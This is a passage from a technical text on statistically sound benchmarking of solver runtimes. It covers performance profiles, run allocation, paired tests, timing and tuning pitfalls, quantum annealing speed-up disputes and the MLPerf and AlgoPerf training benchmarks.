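With all three solvers in the comparison, R is within twice the best time (τ = 2) on three of the five problems and Q on only two. R comes out ahead because P is fastest on problems 4 and 5. Q takes 5 and 2.5 times as long as P on these problems and R takes 20 and 10 times as long, so both count as too slow at τ = 2. Without P, Q is fastest on both problems and is ahead of R at every τ below 4. The total times, 16.7 for Q and 45 for R, are the same with or without P.

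The reversal matters to anyone who can't use the best solver, for example because of its licence. Gould and Scott recommend drawing a series of profiles and removing the leading solver each time until only two remain. Beiranvand and colleagues still advise including a profile of some kind whenever possible, but warn against using one to compare the second-best solver with the third.

In profiles of randomised solvers, chance variation between runs can also look like slowness. Suppose two identical solvers with exponential runtimes run once on each instance. Each solver's profile is then τ/(τ + 1), so each takes more than twice the best time on a third of the instances. With ten identical solvers, each takes more than twice the best time on 82% of the instances, because the best time is then the shortest of ten runs.

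The probabilistic profiles of Barreto and colleagues avoid this. They divide each runtime by the lowest *mean* runtime of any solver on the instance. The profile at τ is the probability that a run takes at most τ times that mean, averaged over the instances. Identical solvers with exponentially distributed runtimes then all have the profile 1 − e^(−τ), however many of them are compared. The method needs several runs of each solver on each instance, and the means have to be stable, which rules out solvers with heavy-tailed runtimes.

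### More instances or more runs

An experimenter with time for 1,000 runs of a solver can run it once on each of 1,000 instances, 1,000 times on one instance, or split the runs some other way. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison of algorithms*, credit Birattari with showing that running it once on each instance gives the most accurate estimate of the solver's mean performance over a class of instances.

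The proof is short. The runtime of one run is the mean for the class, plus a deviation due to the instance, plus a deviation due to the seed. Let σ²(instances) be the variance of the first deviation and σ²(runs) the average variance of the second. If the experimenter draws m instances at random and runs the solver r times on each, the instance deviations average out over m values and the seed deviations over m · r values. The variance of the estimated mean is therefore

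σ²(instances)/m + σ²(runs)/(m · r).

With a fixed total of N = m · r runs, the variance of the mean equals r · σ²(instances)/N + σ²(runs)/N. The second term is the same for every split and the first grows with r, so the variance is lowest at r = 1.

For the test set with mean runtimes of 1 and 1,000 seconds, σ²(instances) is about 249,500 and σ²(runs) about 500,000. The true mean is 500.5 seconds, and 1,000 runs estimate it with these standard errors:

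| Instances | Runs on each | Standard error, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 27 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 |
| 10 | 100 | 160 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |

The result assumes that a new instance costs nothing. If finding or preparing one takes as much time as q runs, minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

r = √(q · σ²(runs)/σ²(instances)).

In the example, the ratio of the variances is about 2, so if a new instance takes as much computing time as 8 runs, the experimenter should make 4 runs on each instance. If only the 300 instances of a standard benchmark are available, the experimenter can use more computing time only by repeating runs on them.

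Campelo and Takahashi agree that the number of instances deserves more attention than the number of runs, but they have other reasons for repeating runs. With one run per instance, a report contains very little about how each algorithm behaves on each instance, and later researchers can't investigate it. Their method repeats runs on each instance until the estimated difference between the solvers there is accurate enough, and chooses the number of instances according to how small a difference the experiment has to detect. The two solvers can get different numbers of runs. For a fixed total number of runs, the estimated difference between two means is most accurate if each solver gets runs in proportion to its standard deviation. Unequal numbers of runs don't bias this estimate, though they do bias a best-of-N comparison.

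Nikolić's advice to use fewer formulas and more runs on each is hard to defend when the claim is about a class of formulas. Spreading the same number of runs over more formulas averages out the variation between seeds just as well, and the variation between formulas better. Repetition is easier to justify when the claim is about the benchmark itself, as in a competition. The set of formulas is then fixed, so σ²(instances) no longer matters, and only more runs on each formula can reduce the effect of chance on the ranking.

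### Tests across instances

Pairing two solvers' runs by instance usually makes a difference between them easier to detect, though pairing by seed number rarely does. Suppose one solver is 20% slower than the other on every instance, both have exponential runtimes, and the instances are half easy and half hard as before. Each solver runs once per instance, and the experimenter compares the logarithms of the runtimes. If the solvers run on separate random sets of instances, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 6,400 instances per solver. If both run on the same instances and the test uses the difference in log runtime on each, about 780 instances are enough, because each instance's difficulty cancels out.

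Chiarandini and colleagues list three paired tests for comparing two solvers run once each on n instances: the sign test, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The t-test uses the average difference in runtime. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same solver. Both need the size of every difference, which is unknown if one of the runs did not finish. The sign test uses only which solver was faster on each instance, so it still works when one solver reaches the cutoff, and it skips instances on which both do.

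On the five instances above, A wins four times and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.38. Even five wins would give 0.06, so this test cannot reach the 5% level with five instances. With 20 instances, a solver has to win at least 15 to reach that level. Beiranvand and colleagues advise using at least 20 problems, and calling anything with only a few problems a case study. For comparing two versions of one algorithm, they suggest 100 or more.

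Repeated runs do not count as extra instances. Suppose A beats B in every run on 13 of 20 instances and loses every run on the other 7, with 50 runs of each solver per instance. A sign test on the 20 instances gives a p-value of 0.26. If the experimenter treats all 1,000 pairs of runs as independent, the score is 650 to 350 and the p-value falls far below one in a billion. That smaller p-value is evidence about these 20 instances, but it is little evidence about how the solvers would compare on others. The usual remedy is to reduce each solver's runs on an instance to one figure, such as the mean or median, and test the 20 resulting pairs.

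Very large test sets have the opposite problem. Campelo and Takahashi warn that, with enough instances, a test will detect even tiny differences, which may come from implementation details or slightly better tuning. In the exponential case above, 10,000 instances are enough to detect a difference of about 5%. Campelo and Takahashi recommend deciding before the experiment on the smallest difference that matters in practice, and calculating the number of instances from it. If d is that difference divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences, a paired t-test needs about 7.8/d² instances for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. For d = 0.5 this is about 31, and for d = 0.1 about 780.

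Each further test adds another chance of a false alarm. If c independent tests each have a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good solvers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ᶜ. Chiarandini and colleagues give 14% for three comparisons. Comparing every pair among ten solvers takes 45 tests, which would raise the chance to about 90%. Testing each of 300 instances separately will produce about 15 "significant" differences between two identical solvers.

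Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests, c. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/c, the next with 5%/(c − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni's limit is 0.017 and only the first test passes. Holm's limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, and all three pass. Chiarandini and colleagues prefer Holm's method because it detects more real differences with the same protection against false alarms. Planning fewer tests also helps. Someone proposing a new solver only has to compare it with the nine existing ones, which takes 9 tests instead of the 45 needed to compare all ten with each other.

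### Reaching a verdict with fewer runs

In many comparisons, the difference is large enough that the experimenter could stop early. *Racing* methods such as F-Race, which choose among many settings of one solver, run all the remaining candidates on one new random instance at a time. They drop a candidate as soon as a statistical test shows that it is worse than the best, and use the remaining computing time for the others. Repeating the test after every instance makes false differences more likely, as it does when an experimenter adds runs until a difference appears, so each test needs a stricter significance threshold. Campelo and Takahashi criticise several earlier methods of this kind for leaving the threshold unchanged.

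Matricon, Anastacio and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Comparison of Algorithm Performance Through Instance Selection*, also choose which instances to run. They compare a new solver with an established one, and assume that the runtimes of the established solver and several others are already on record for the whole test set. An instance that every solver finishes in about the same time is little help in deciding which one is better. One of their methods therefore scores each instance by the variance of its expected runtime divided by the mean, and runs the instances with the highest scores first. If earlier solvers took 20, 60 and 100 seconds on an instance, its score is about 18. If they took 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 seconds, its score is 0.07, and running the new solver on it would take about a quarter of an hour and provide almost no information. After each run, they use a second rule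 to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to stop.

They tried 15 combinations of selection and stopping rules on records from SAT solving and two other kinds of problem. Most combinations picked the right solver in about 95% of cases using less than a third of the computing time of a full comparison, and the best needed less than 15%.

The right solver here means the one that wins on the full test set. Matricon and colleagues treat every solver as deterministic, with one fixed runtime per instance, so a method that reproduces the result of the full comparison counts as correct even if that result came from lucky seeds. Their method also assumes that roughly the same instances are easy for the challenger as for earlier solvers, which is least likely for a new kind of algorithm. Because the chosen instances are not a random sample, their average runtime does not estimate the solver's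 mean. The method suits a developer who tries many changes and can accept an occasional wrong verdict, as long as they then run the surviving versions on the full test set with new seeds.

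## What counts as runtime: clocks, hardware, tuning and hidden work

Most runtimes so far have been given simply in seconds. Experimenters have to decide which clock to read, which machine to use and whether to count the work of preparing the solver, and any of these decisions can change how the algorithms rank.

### Wall-clock time, processor time and operation counts

*Wall-clock time* is the time between the start and end of a run. *Processor time*, or CPU time, is the time the processor's cores spend working on the run, summed over all cores. A program that keeps four cores busy for 10 seconds has a wall-clock time of 10 seconds and a processor time of 40 seconds.

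Wall-clock time doesn't account for the number of cores, so it favours a solver that uses many of them. Processor time is added up across cores, so it doesn't show that a solver can finish in a quarter of the time on four cores as on one. It also leaves out time the program spends waiting for a disk. Neither measures memory use, and a solver that saves time by storing large tables may not run at all on a smaller computer.

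An *operation count*, such as the number of steps in a run-length distribution, leaves out how long each step takes. If a new rule for choosing which variable to flip halves the number of flips but triples the time per flip, the solver looks twice as fast by operation count but takes 1.5 times as long to run.

Measured runtime can also change when the search does not. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) describes a local search solver that took the same number of search steps but whose runtime differed by up to 20% depending on whether it was given the full path to the instance file or a shorter one. The solver stored the path next to its data, so the length of the path affected how often the processor had to fetch data from slow main memory.

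They recommend processor time for programs that use one core, because other programs on the machine disturb it less than wall-clock time. The processor clock can be too coarse for runs of a few milliseconds, so they suggest counting search steps or memory accesses instead, after checking that the count rises and falls with the runtime.

### Controlling the machine

Programs running on the same machine compete for cores, memory and the disk. Linux control groups, or cgroups, can limit, account for and isolate the resources that a set of processes uses (Arpaci-Dusseau, 2023, *Benchmarking Linux CGroup and Schedule Idle*). BenchExec, a benchmarking tool common in software verification, uses cgroups to measure and limit each run.

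When a solver starts other programs, measurements of a run need to include all of its processes. *Evaluating Datalog Tools for Meta-reasoning over OWL 2 QL* (2024) reports that a simpler tool undercounted the resources used by a database system that started other programs, so the paper used BenchExec for that system instead.

*Parallel Program Analysis on Path Ranges* (2024) limits every program verifier it compares to 15 minutes of processor time, 4 cores and 15 GB of memory, which is a typical set of limits. A verifier that keeps all four cores busy has to stop after 3 minutes and 45 seconds of wall-clock time, while one that uses a single core can run for the full 15 minutes.

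Experimenters who can't use BenchExec have to reproduce its controls themselves. The script in *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) gave each run its own cores on machines with hyper-threading turned off, so that two runs never shared a physical core. But assigning a run to a core doesn't keep other programs off that core, so *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) confines the operating system and the container software to three cores of their own.

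Timing errors distort scores most when runs end near the cutoff. Suppose other programs slow the machine by 10% while solver B runs. Nine of its ten runs take 10% longer, but the longest, which would now need 104.5 seconds, times out at the 100-second cutoff. B's PAR-2 rises by 30%, from 47.5 to 61.8 seconds, and its PAR-10 roughly triples to 141.8 seconds. The same slowdown would raise A's PAR-2 only from 63.1 to 63.4 seconds, because its finished runs all end long before the cutoff.

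The slowdown can be much larger than 10%. When Eggensperger and colleagues ran hundreds of experiments that all wrote to one shared file system, some runs took 100 times as long as they should have. Writing to each machine's own disk solved the problem.

Hardware can also change a ranking on quiet machines. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three SAT solvers on rented Amazon servers and again on a university cluster, with these PAR-10 scores in seconds:

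| Solver | Amazon servers | University cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Minisat-HACK-999ED | 187 | 205 |
| Clasp | 215 | 193 |
| Lingeling | 231 | 208 |

Each score comes from the best of 12 tuning runs, so chance may explain part of the reversal. But with the settings found on the Amazon servers, Minisat-HACK-999ED came last on the cluster. An experimenter who copies a rival algorithm's runtimes from an earlier paper that used different hardware can therefore rank the algorithms wrongly.

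### Tuning as unreported runtime

Most solvers have settings that affect their speed, and developers often try many of them before publishing a result. These trial runs take computing time that the published runtimes leave out.

Tuning can make a solver much faster. In *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown list PAR-10 scores for a SAT solver called Spear. On software-verification problems, it scored 466 seconds with the default settings and 1.37 seconds with the best known ones. On another set of verification problems, the scores were 1,393 and 795 seconds. A researcher who renamed the tuned version and compared it with the default one on the first set could report a new solver 340 times as fast as Spear. Eggensperger and colleagues therefore consider a comparison fair only if the experimenter tunes every solver in it.

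They recommend doing this with a *configurator*, a program that repeatedly picks a setting and an instance, runs the solver up to a cutoff, and keeps the best setting it has found. Their rule of thumb is to give it at least as much time as the default settings need for 200 to 1,000 instances. If tuning halves the runtime, each later instance saves half of a default run, so the time saved matches the time spent on tuning after 400 to 2,000 instances. With 16 parallel tuning runs, as in some of their own experiments, matching the total processor time takes 16 times as many instances. For a user with a hundred problems to solve, the default runtime is the more realistic figure. A report should give both runtimes and the processor time spent on tuning, and each solver should get the same amount of tuning time.

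Tuning on the instances used for the final comparison also biases the results, because some settings are good only on those instances. Eggensperger and colleagues repeated an experiment in which other researchers had tuned Lingeling on easier industrial formulas and tested it on harder ones. The tuned settings did better on the training formulas but not on the test formulas, and the correlation between training and test scores was only 0.15. The correlation was 0.99 for Clasp on a puzzle about placing rooks on a chessboard, where the instances resembled each other.

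A configurator can also overfit to seeds. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned a local search solver on a single formula, using 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds, and then measured the chosen settings on 1,000 new seeds. With one seed, the score improved fastest during tuning, but the improvement did not carry over to the new seeds. The configurator did best when it varied the number of seeds itself, running promising settings on more of them.

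### When the configurator finds a bug

A configurator that optimises only for speed will also select settings that make a solver fast by triggering errors. In 2012, Eggensperger and colleagues found settings that seemed to make the SAT solver Glucose faster than any other on industrial formulas. With these settings, Glucose wrongly reported that some satisfiable formulas had no solution, so it was no longer a Las Vegas algorithm. They advise checking every answer during tuning and counting wrong answers and crashes as the worst possible result.

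The script that connects a configurator to a solver can be faulty too. In a published comparison of the configurators GGA++ and SMAC, the script for SMAC was supposed to stop each solver run at the cutoff, but it stopped only the command shell that had launched the solver. The solver kept running, sometimes for days. To test the effect, Eggensperger and colleagues ran SMAC with a similarly broken script on five 16-core machines. Only one machine finished within the planned two days. A day later, three were frozen and one was unreachable. The researchers recommend using the same well-tested script for every configurator, with a separate program to enforce the time and memory limits.

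### Settings, instances and cutoffs

Anyone with a tuning budget has to decide how many settings to try, how many instances to run each one on, and how long to let each run last. Hutter and colleagues studied this trade-off for six combinations of solver and problem set. They ran 1,000 settings of each solver on every instance, with a cutoff of 5 or 300 seconds. They then used the recorded runtimes to simulate smaller tuning experiments, picking the best setting on a few random instances and scoring it on others.

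With only ten training instances, the chosen setting often scored far better in training than on the test instances. In two of the six cases, trying more settings made the test score worse, because it gave more chances to pick a setting that had done well in training by luck. With CPLEX, a commercial optimiser, on a very mixed set of problems, even tuning on 70 training instances produced a setting slightly worse than the default. Yet one of the 1,000 settings scored 54.1 seconds on the full set, against 74.4 for the default.

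Researchers usually set a cutoff that few runs reach, which leaves time for fewer instances. Hutter and colleagues found that a shorter cutoff with more instances often works better. With 150 seconds for each setting of Spear on the IBM verification problems, using all 50 training instances with a 3-second cutoff worked best, although the final test allowed 300 seconds. CPLEX on auction problems was the exception. With 100 seconds per setting, 20 instances with a 5-second cutoff gave better results than 200 instances with a half-second cutoff.

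Ranking all the candidates requires a longer cutoff than finding one good candidate. Hutter and colleagues reanalysed the results of the ten finalists in the 2007 SAT Competition, which had a cutoff of 5,000 seconds. A cutoff of about 300 seconds was enough to pick a very good solver, but an accurate ranking of all ten needed much longer runs. With only a tenth of the computing time, the organisers would do better to shorten the cutoff than to drop instances.

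### Time to solution on a quantum annealer

Comparisons of quantum and classical computers raise all of these problems at once. A *quantum annealer*, such as those made by the company D-Wave, looks for the values of +1 or −1 for N variables that minimise an energy

H(s) = Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ,

where the numbers Jᵢⱼ and hᵢ define the instance. Each variable corresponds to one or more *qubits*, which on these machines are small superconducting circuits. The machine puts the qubits into a simple quantum state, gradually turns on the interactions described by H over a chosen annealing time, and then reads out the values. The result is the best possible one only with some probability p, so users repeat the process many times.

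The annealer itself is a Monte Carlo algorithm, because its output does not show whether a better solution exists. In benchmarks, however, an exact classical solver usually finds the lowest energy in advance. The experimenter can then check every output against that value, so the repeated runs behave like a Las Vegas algorithm.

*Time to solution* (TTS) is the time needed for a 99% chance of at least one success. If each run succeeds with probability p, then R runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴿ. Setting this to 0.01 gives R = ln(1 − 0.99)/ln(1 − p), so for runs of length t,

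TTS = t · ln(1 − 0.99) / ln(1 − p).

For solver A, stopped at 10 seconds, p is 0.7, so the formula gives 3.8 runs, or about 38 seconds. The expected time with the same restarts was 8.7 seconds. TTS is much longer because it is the time needed for a 99% chance of success, and because it counts the full 10 seconds even for runs that finish in 3. An annealer, though, does use the full run length every time.

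If A runs for 100 seconds at a time, p is still 0.7 and TTS rises to 382 seconds. Restarts make no difference when the runtime is exponential with mean μ, so TTS is 4.6μ for any run length short enough to need several runs.

### How a fixed run length fakes a scaling advantage

Quantum annealers are still small, so researchers often study how time to solution grows with problem size, hoping to predict how larger machines will perform. In *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (2014), Rønnow, Wang and colleagues showed that a badly chosen run length can make this growth look slower than it is.

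Suppose a solver has an exponential runtime with a mean of 1 microsecond (µs) on the smallest problems, and the mean doubles with each step in size. A rival needs 10 µs on the smallest problems and 50% more with each step. If the solver can't run for less than 20 µs at a time, the times to solution, in µs, are:

| Problem size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, best run length | 4.6 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 73.7 |
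| Solver, runs of 20 µs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Rival | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 50.6 |
| True speed-up over the rival | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Apparent speed-up over the rival | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The solver's true speed-up falls with each increase in problem size, but an experimenter who can test only the first three sizes will see an apparent rise from 0.5 to 1.1 and may predict a large advantage on bigger problems. A 20 µs run is far longer than the solver needs on small problems, so its time to solution stays flat at first. Finding the best run length separately for each size corrects the error.

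Rønnow and colleagues could not find the best annealing time for the 503-qubit D-Wave Two, because even its shortest setting, 20 µs, was too long at every size they tested. This error could only make the machine's scaling look better. They compared it with simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Simulated annealing still scaled better on the largest problems across the whole set of instances, so they concluded that there was no speed-up on this benchmark. On a subset of instances, the machine's advantage seemed to grow with size, but they called that result inconclusive. They also corrected for hardware, since a larger problem uses more of the annealer's qubits while a classical processor stays the same size.

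According to *Test-driving 1000 qubits* (2017), a later experiment on a machine with 2,027 qubits was the first to find the best annealing time within the range the hardware allowed. It was therefore the first that could support a claim of better scaling, though only against similar classical algorithms.

### Leaving out the read-out

Munoz Bauza and Lidar (2024), in *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, followed the advice on run lengths. They measured *time to epsilon*, the version of TTS in which a run succeeds if its energy is within a fraction ε of the lowest. They compared the annealer with a refined form of parallel tempering, a classical algorithm that searches at several simulated temperatures at once and swaps states between them. With ε = 1.25%, the time grew with problem size N like N^1.15 for the annealer and N^1.87 for parallel tempering. A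 problem ten times as large would take the annealer about 14 times as long and parallel tempering about 74 times as long. The exponent of 1.15 comes from only the three largest problem sizes, because the best annealing time on smaller ones may have been below the machine's minimum.

Munoz Bauza and Lidar's times include only the annealing, which took 0.5 to 27 µs per run. They left out the readout, which could take 200 µs, because it differs between generations of hardware and obscures the part of the runtime whose growth they wanted to measure. For the same reason, they did not rely on the annealer's absolute speed, which appeared to be 10,000 times that of the classical method.

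Tuziemski, Pawłowski and colleagues (2025), in *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages*, reran the experiment. They got the same result when they counted only annealing time, but when they added programming, read-out and the pauses between runs, the time to epsilon hardly changed with problem size. Read-out dominates that time, just as the overlong run length did in the invented example, so the flat curve isn't evidence of excellent scaling. Tuziemski and colleagues conclude that a real test would need annealing times above 200 µs and much larger machines.

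Rønnow and colleagues had also left out set-up and read-out when they studied scaling, arguing that these matter less as problems grow. That is reasonable for a question about future machines, provided that read-out time grows more slowly than annealing time. But a user today also waits for the read-out, and no user of this machine could have had the reported advantage.

The choice of competing algorithm also matters. In *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*, Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2025), from the same group, tested simulated bifurcation, a classical method that runs on graphics processors. On the same instances, it scaled about as well as the annealer or better, even with simulated bifurcation's overheads included. They concede that on another class of problems, three-dimensional spin glasses, the annealer scales better if one counts only annealing time.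 Results in favour of either method need care. *Simulated Bifurcation Quantum Annealing* (2026) calls time to epsilon "a problematic metric", because reliable estimates take great care and a lot of computing.

### Choosing a weak rival

D-Wave has also claimed that its machines can simulate quantum magnets in ways that classical computers cannot. The review *Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports that the company's researchers judged two of the leading classical methods uncompetitive and used only a third method for most of their comparisons. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025) then presented a classical method that simulated some of the same systems accurately and efficiently.

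D-Wave's researchers and their co-authors replied within weeks in a *Comment on* that paper (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that the new method had reached only 54 qubits in three dimensions, against 567 on the annealer, and had computed only the simpler statistics. By a rough extrapolation, the harder ones would take hundreds of thousands of processor-years at full size. The method had also not been tried on the biclique, the densest pattern of connections. They accepted that the classical work had narrowed the range of problems on which the annealer was ahead, but not that it had overturned the claim. The dispute has continued. The review describes classical simulations of more than 300 qubits, and *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (2026) addresses the biclique case.

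The company Kipu Quantum claimed a runtime advantage using IBM quantum computers, which run a sequence of separate operations instead of annealing. In *Runtime Quantum Advantage with Digital Quantum Optimization*, Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues (2025) reported good solutions in a few seconds at most, faster than simulated annealing and CPLEX. They calculated the runtime from an assumed rate of 10,000 repetitions per second and left out the time to compile the quantum program. CPLEX also solved a converted version of each problem, because it can't handle terms that multiply three variables.

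Tuziemski and colleagues object that the calculation also leaves out about 1.6 seconds of overhead for the classical steps, and that the results cover only the best instance or an average of five. The original instances were not public, so they generated similar ones, on which simulated bifurcation did better. They reported their own results just as selectively, to show how easily this can produce a claim of superiority.

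Farré, Ordog and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Quantum Annealing and BF-DCQO*, tested the same algorithm as other studies had used it, but replaced the quantum computer with a trivial classical step. This step starts from random values and goes through the variables once, flipping each one if that lowers the energy. The results were as good or better. On one problem, this version took 0.03 seconds, against an estimated 23.5 seconds or more with the quantum computer. Farré and colleagues work for D-Wave, a competitor, but they published their instances and solutions, so others can check the test.

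Kipu's researchers, with colleagues at IBM and the Zuse Institute Berlin, responded with a more careful experiment. *The Quest for Quantum Advantage in Combinatorial Optimization* (Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues, 2026) measured the time spent on classical steps as well as on the quantum processor, and compared the method with stronger competing algorithms. On one set of problems, each attempt by Kipu's method took 0.76 seconds on average, and its typical time to solution was 13.7 seconds. Simulated annealing took 45.7 seconds, but an improved version of parallel tempering took 1.9 seconds.

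They also list the delays they still left out: about 0.5 seconds for compiling, 0.8 for submitting the job, 3 for preparing it on IBM's servers and 2 for returning the results. They argue that a single compilation can serve all instances, that a closer connection to the machine could remove much of the rest, and that they left out similar delays for the classical solvers. A time to solution of 13.7 seconds corresponds to about 18 attempts. If a user submitted each attempt separately, the submission, preparation and return delays would raise the total to about two minutes.

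They conclude that the results do not establish a quantum advantage. They defined the target as the best energy their own method reached, which was the true optimum in 14 of the 20 instances and within 0.33% of it in the rest. They did not repeat the experiment with a classical substitute for the quantum step, so they could not say how much that step contributed.

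## Time to target in machine-learning training

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps until the network does a task well. Benchmarks often fix a quality level in advance, such as classifying 75.9% of test images correctly, and measure the *time to target*, the time a training run takes to reach that level. The initial weights and the order of the training examples depend on a seed, so this time varies from run to run. Many benchmarks also set a time limit, and a run that hits the limit before reaching the target is censored.

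Training runtimes vary much less than those of a SAT solver, though. *Contributing*, a guide from MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, lists the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, for eight training benchmarks. None is above 10%, while an exponentially distributed runtime has a CV of 100%. A training run improves gradually and can't finish in its first few steps, so racing several seeds saves little time. With a CV of 5%, the fastest of ten runs takes about 8% less time than the average run, and the race uses about nine times as much computing as a single run.

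### Reaching the target by luck

A SAT solver checks its answer against every clause, whereas the clock on a training run stops the first time an estimate of the network's quality meets the target. The benchmark makes this estimate at regular intervals on a *validation set*, a collection of examples kept out of training.

This measurement is noisy, because the weights keep changing and the validation set may change too. Suppose a network's average performance has levelled off short of the target by two standard deviations of this noise. Each measurement then has a 2.3% chance of meeting the target anyway. If the noise is independent between measurements, the chance that at least one of thirty meets the target is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. One such measurement is enough for the run to count as a success, an error that can't occur with a Las Vegas algorithm.

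Measuring less often reduces this risk but makes the times coarser. In a benchmark based on the language model GPT-3, a run needs about 580,000 training examples, and MLCommons chose to measure every 24,576 examples. The measurements take about 8% as long as the training, and a run that narrowly misses the target has to train about 4% longer before it is measured again.

Noise also spreads out the finishing times of runs whose true quality reaches the target. If quality improves at a rate s near the target and the measurements scatter by σ, the finishing time scatters by roughly σ/s. Where the learning curve is nearly flat, s is small, so a little noise shifts the time a lot. MLCommons therefore recommends a target just after the bend where fast early progress ends, and requires all of the 10 to 100 seeds in a trial to reach it.

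For a benchmark that trains the language model GPT-OSS 20B, MLCommons (2026) reduced the CV from about 15% to less than 5%. The reference program had reshuffled the validation data before each measurement, which caused spikes in the measured error. It now always uses the same 1,024 examples. The developers also changed a numerical constant in the training algorithm and fixed the spread of the initial weights. By the earlier formula for the number of runs, detecting a 10% difference between two systems takes about 39 runs of each at a CV of 15%, but four or five at 5%. The measurement still has sampling error, but the error is now the same for every submitter, and the target means a certain quality on those 1,024 examples.

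### The MLPerf rules

MLPerf Training compares computer systems. In its Closed division, every submitter trains the model used in a reference program and may tune only a few listed settings. For GPT-OSS 20B, these are the batch size (the number of examples per step), the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its full value.

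The number of runs is ten for most benchmarks, five for an object-detection model and three for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that is very expensive to train. Submitters can't choose their seeds. The rules let a random-number generator be seeded only from the clock, the operating system's source of randomness, or another generator seeded in one of these ways.

A checking program then compares the submission with *reference convergence points* (RCPs), which record how many training examples the reference program needed. MLCommons asks for at least twice as many reference seeds as a submission has runs, and for at least three batch sizes. The GitHub user psyhtest reports in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs* that a submission for a smaller Llama model failed this check. Twenty reference runs had needed 215,040 examples on average, and the checker accepted averages down to 206,333.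 The submission averaged 180,576, 16% fewer than the reference.

If a submission's ten runs behaved like the reference runs, their average would fall below that limit by chance about 1% of the time. The limit would also stop someone who secretly made 30 runs and submitted the fastest ten, because these would average about 202,000 examples. But the fastest ten of 15 runs would average about 208,500 examples and pass, giving the submission an unearned gain of 3%.

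A result can also fail the check because its settings are better than the reference's. The two workarounds that psyhtest lists are to lengthen the warm-up so that the model learns more slowly, and to have the chip maker NVIDIA supply new reference runs. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf has also normalised times afterwards for results that needed fewer passes over the data than the reference did with the same settings.

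The final score is the average time after dropping the fastest and the slowest run. Solver B from the running example would score 45.0 seconds instead of 47.5. Solver A would still have two unfinished runs, so the rule works only if nearly every run reaches the target. With three runs, the score is the middle time, which has a standard error of about 2.7% at a CV of 4%. With ten runs and a CV of 5%, the scores of two equally fast systems would still differ by more than 4.5% in one comparison out of twenty. MLCommons puts the remaining error at very roughly 2.5% for image benchmarks and 5% for the others, so a lead of 2 or 3% may be due to chance.

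Reducing the variation can make a benchmark less like real training. A benchmark based on the language model DeepSeek-V3 starts from a partly trained model and has a CV of only 1.5% (MLCommons, 2026). DeepSeek-V3 sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, and early in training it uses them very unevenly. This phase is a small part of a full training run but would have taken up about half of the benchmark. Starting from a partly trained model makes the benchmark more representative of long runs, but its result leaves out a phase that anyone training such a model from scratch has to go through.

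### AlgoPerf and its targets

MLPerf's Closed division compares machines while keeping the training method nearly fixed. AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, compares training algorithms on the same machine. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) set out its design, which scores each algorithm on several tasks together and requires entrants to account for the tuning they need. The design also included randomly altered tasks to discourage entrants from fitting their algorithms to known ones.

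There are two sets of rules. Under the external-tuning rules, entrants supply a range of settings, the organisers try several of them on each task, and the best result counts. This is a best-of-N score, but the tuning rules are the same for everyone. Under the self-tuning rules, one configuration has to work on every task, and the time limits are 50% longer. An algorithm may adjust itself during a run, but the time this takes counts towards its runtime.

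The first competition involved about 4,000 training runs. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), the winner under external tuning, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline. The self-tuning winner was Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of the widely used AdamW algorithm that needs no schedule for lowering the learning rate.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a new self-tuning round with 13 entries. The nine tasks include translation, speech recognition and image classification, and their time limits range from about 1.1 to 26.8 hours on four graphics processors. One attempt at all nine takes up to 4.6 days, and the researchers repeated each entry three times.

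The score is the area under a performance profile from τ = 1 to τ = 4, divided by 3. Each task is worth up to a ninth of a point, and an entry that takes τ times as long as the fastest earns (4 − τ)/3 of that. An entry that takes four times as long earns nothing, the same as one that never reaches the target. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) notes that the profile depends on the whole set of competing algorithms, as Dolan and Moré's profiles do.

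These are some of the results, including the ranks when every target is 10% easier:

| Entry | Targets reached, of 9 | Score | Rank | Rank with easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.568 | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.519 | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 0.441 | 5 | 1 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 0.423 | 6 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 3 | 0.246 | 12 | 2 |

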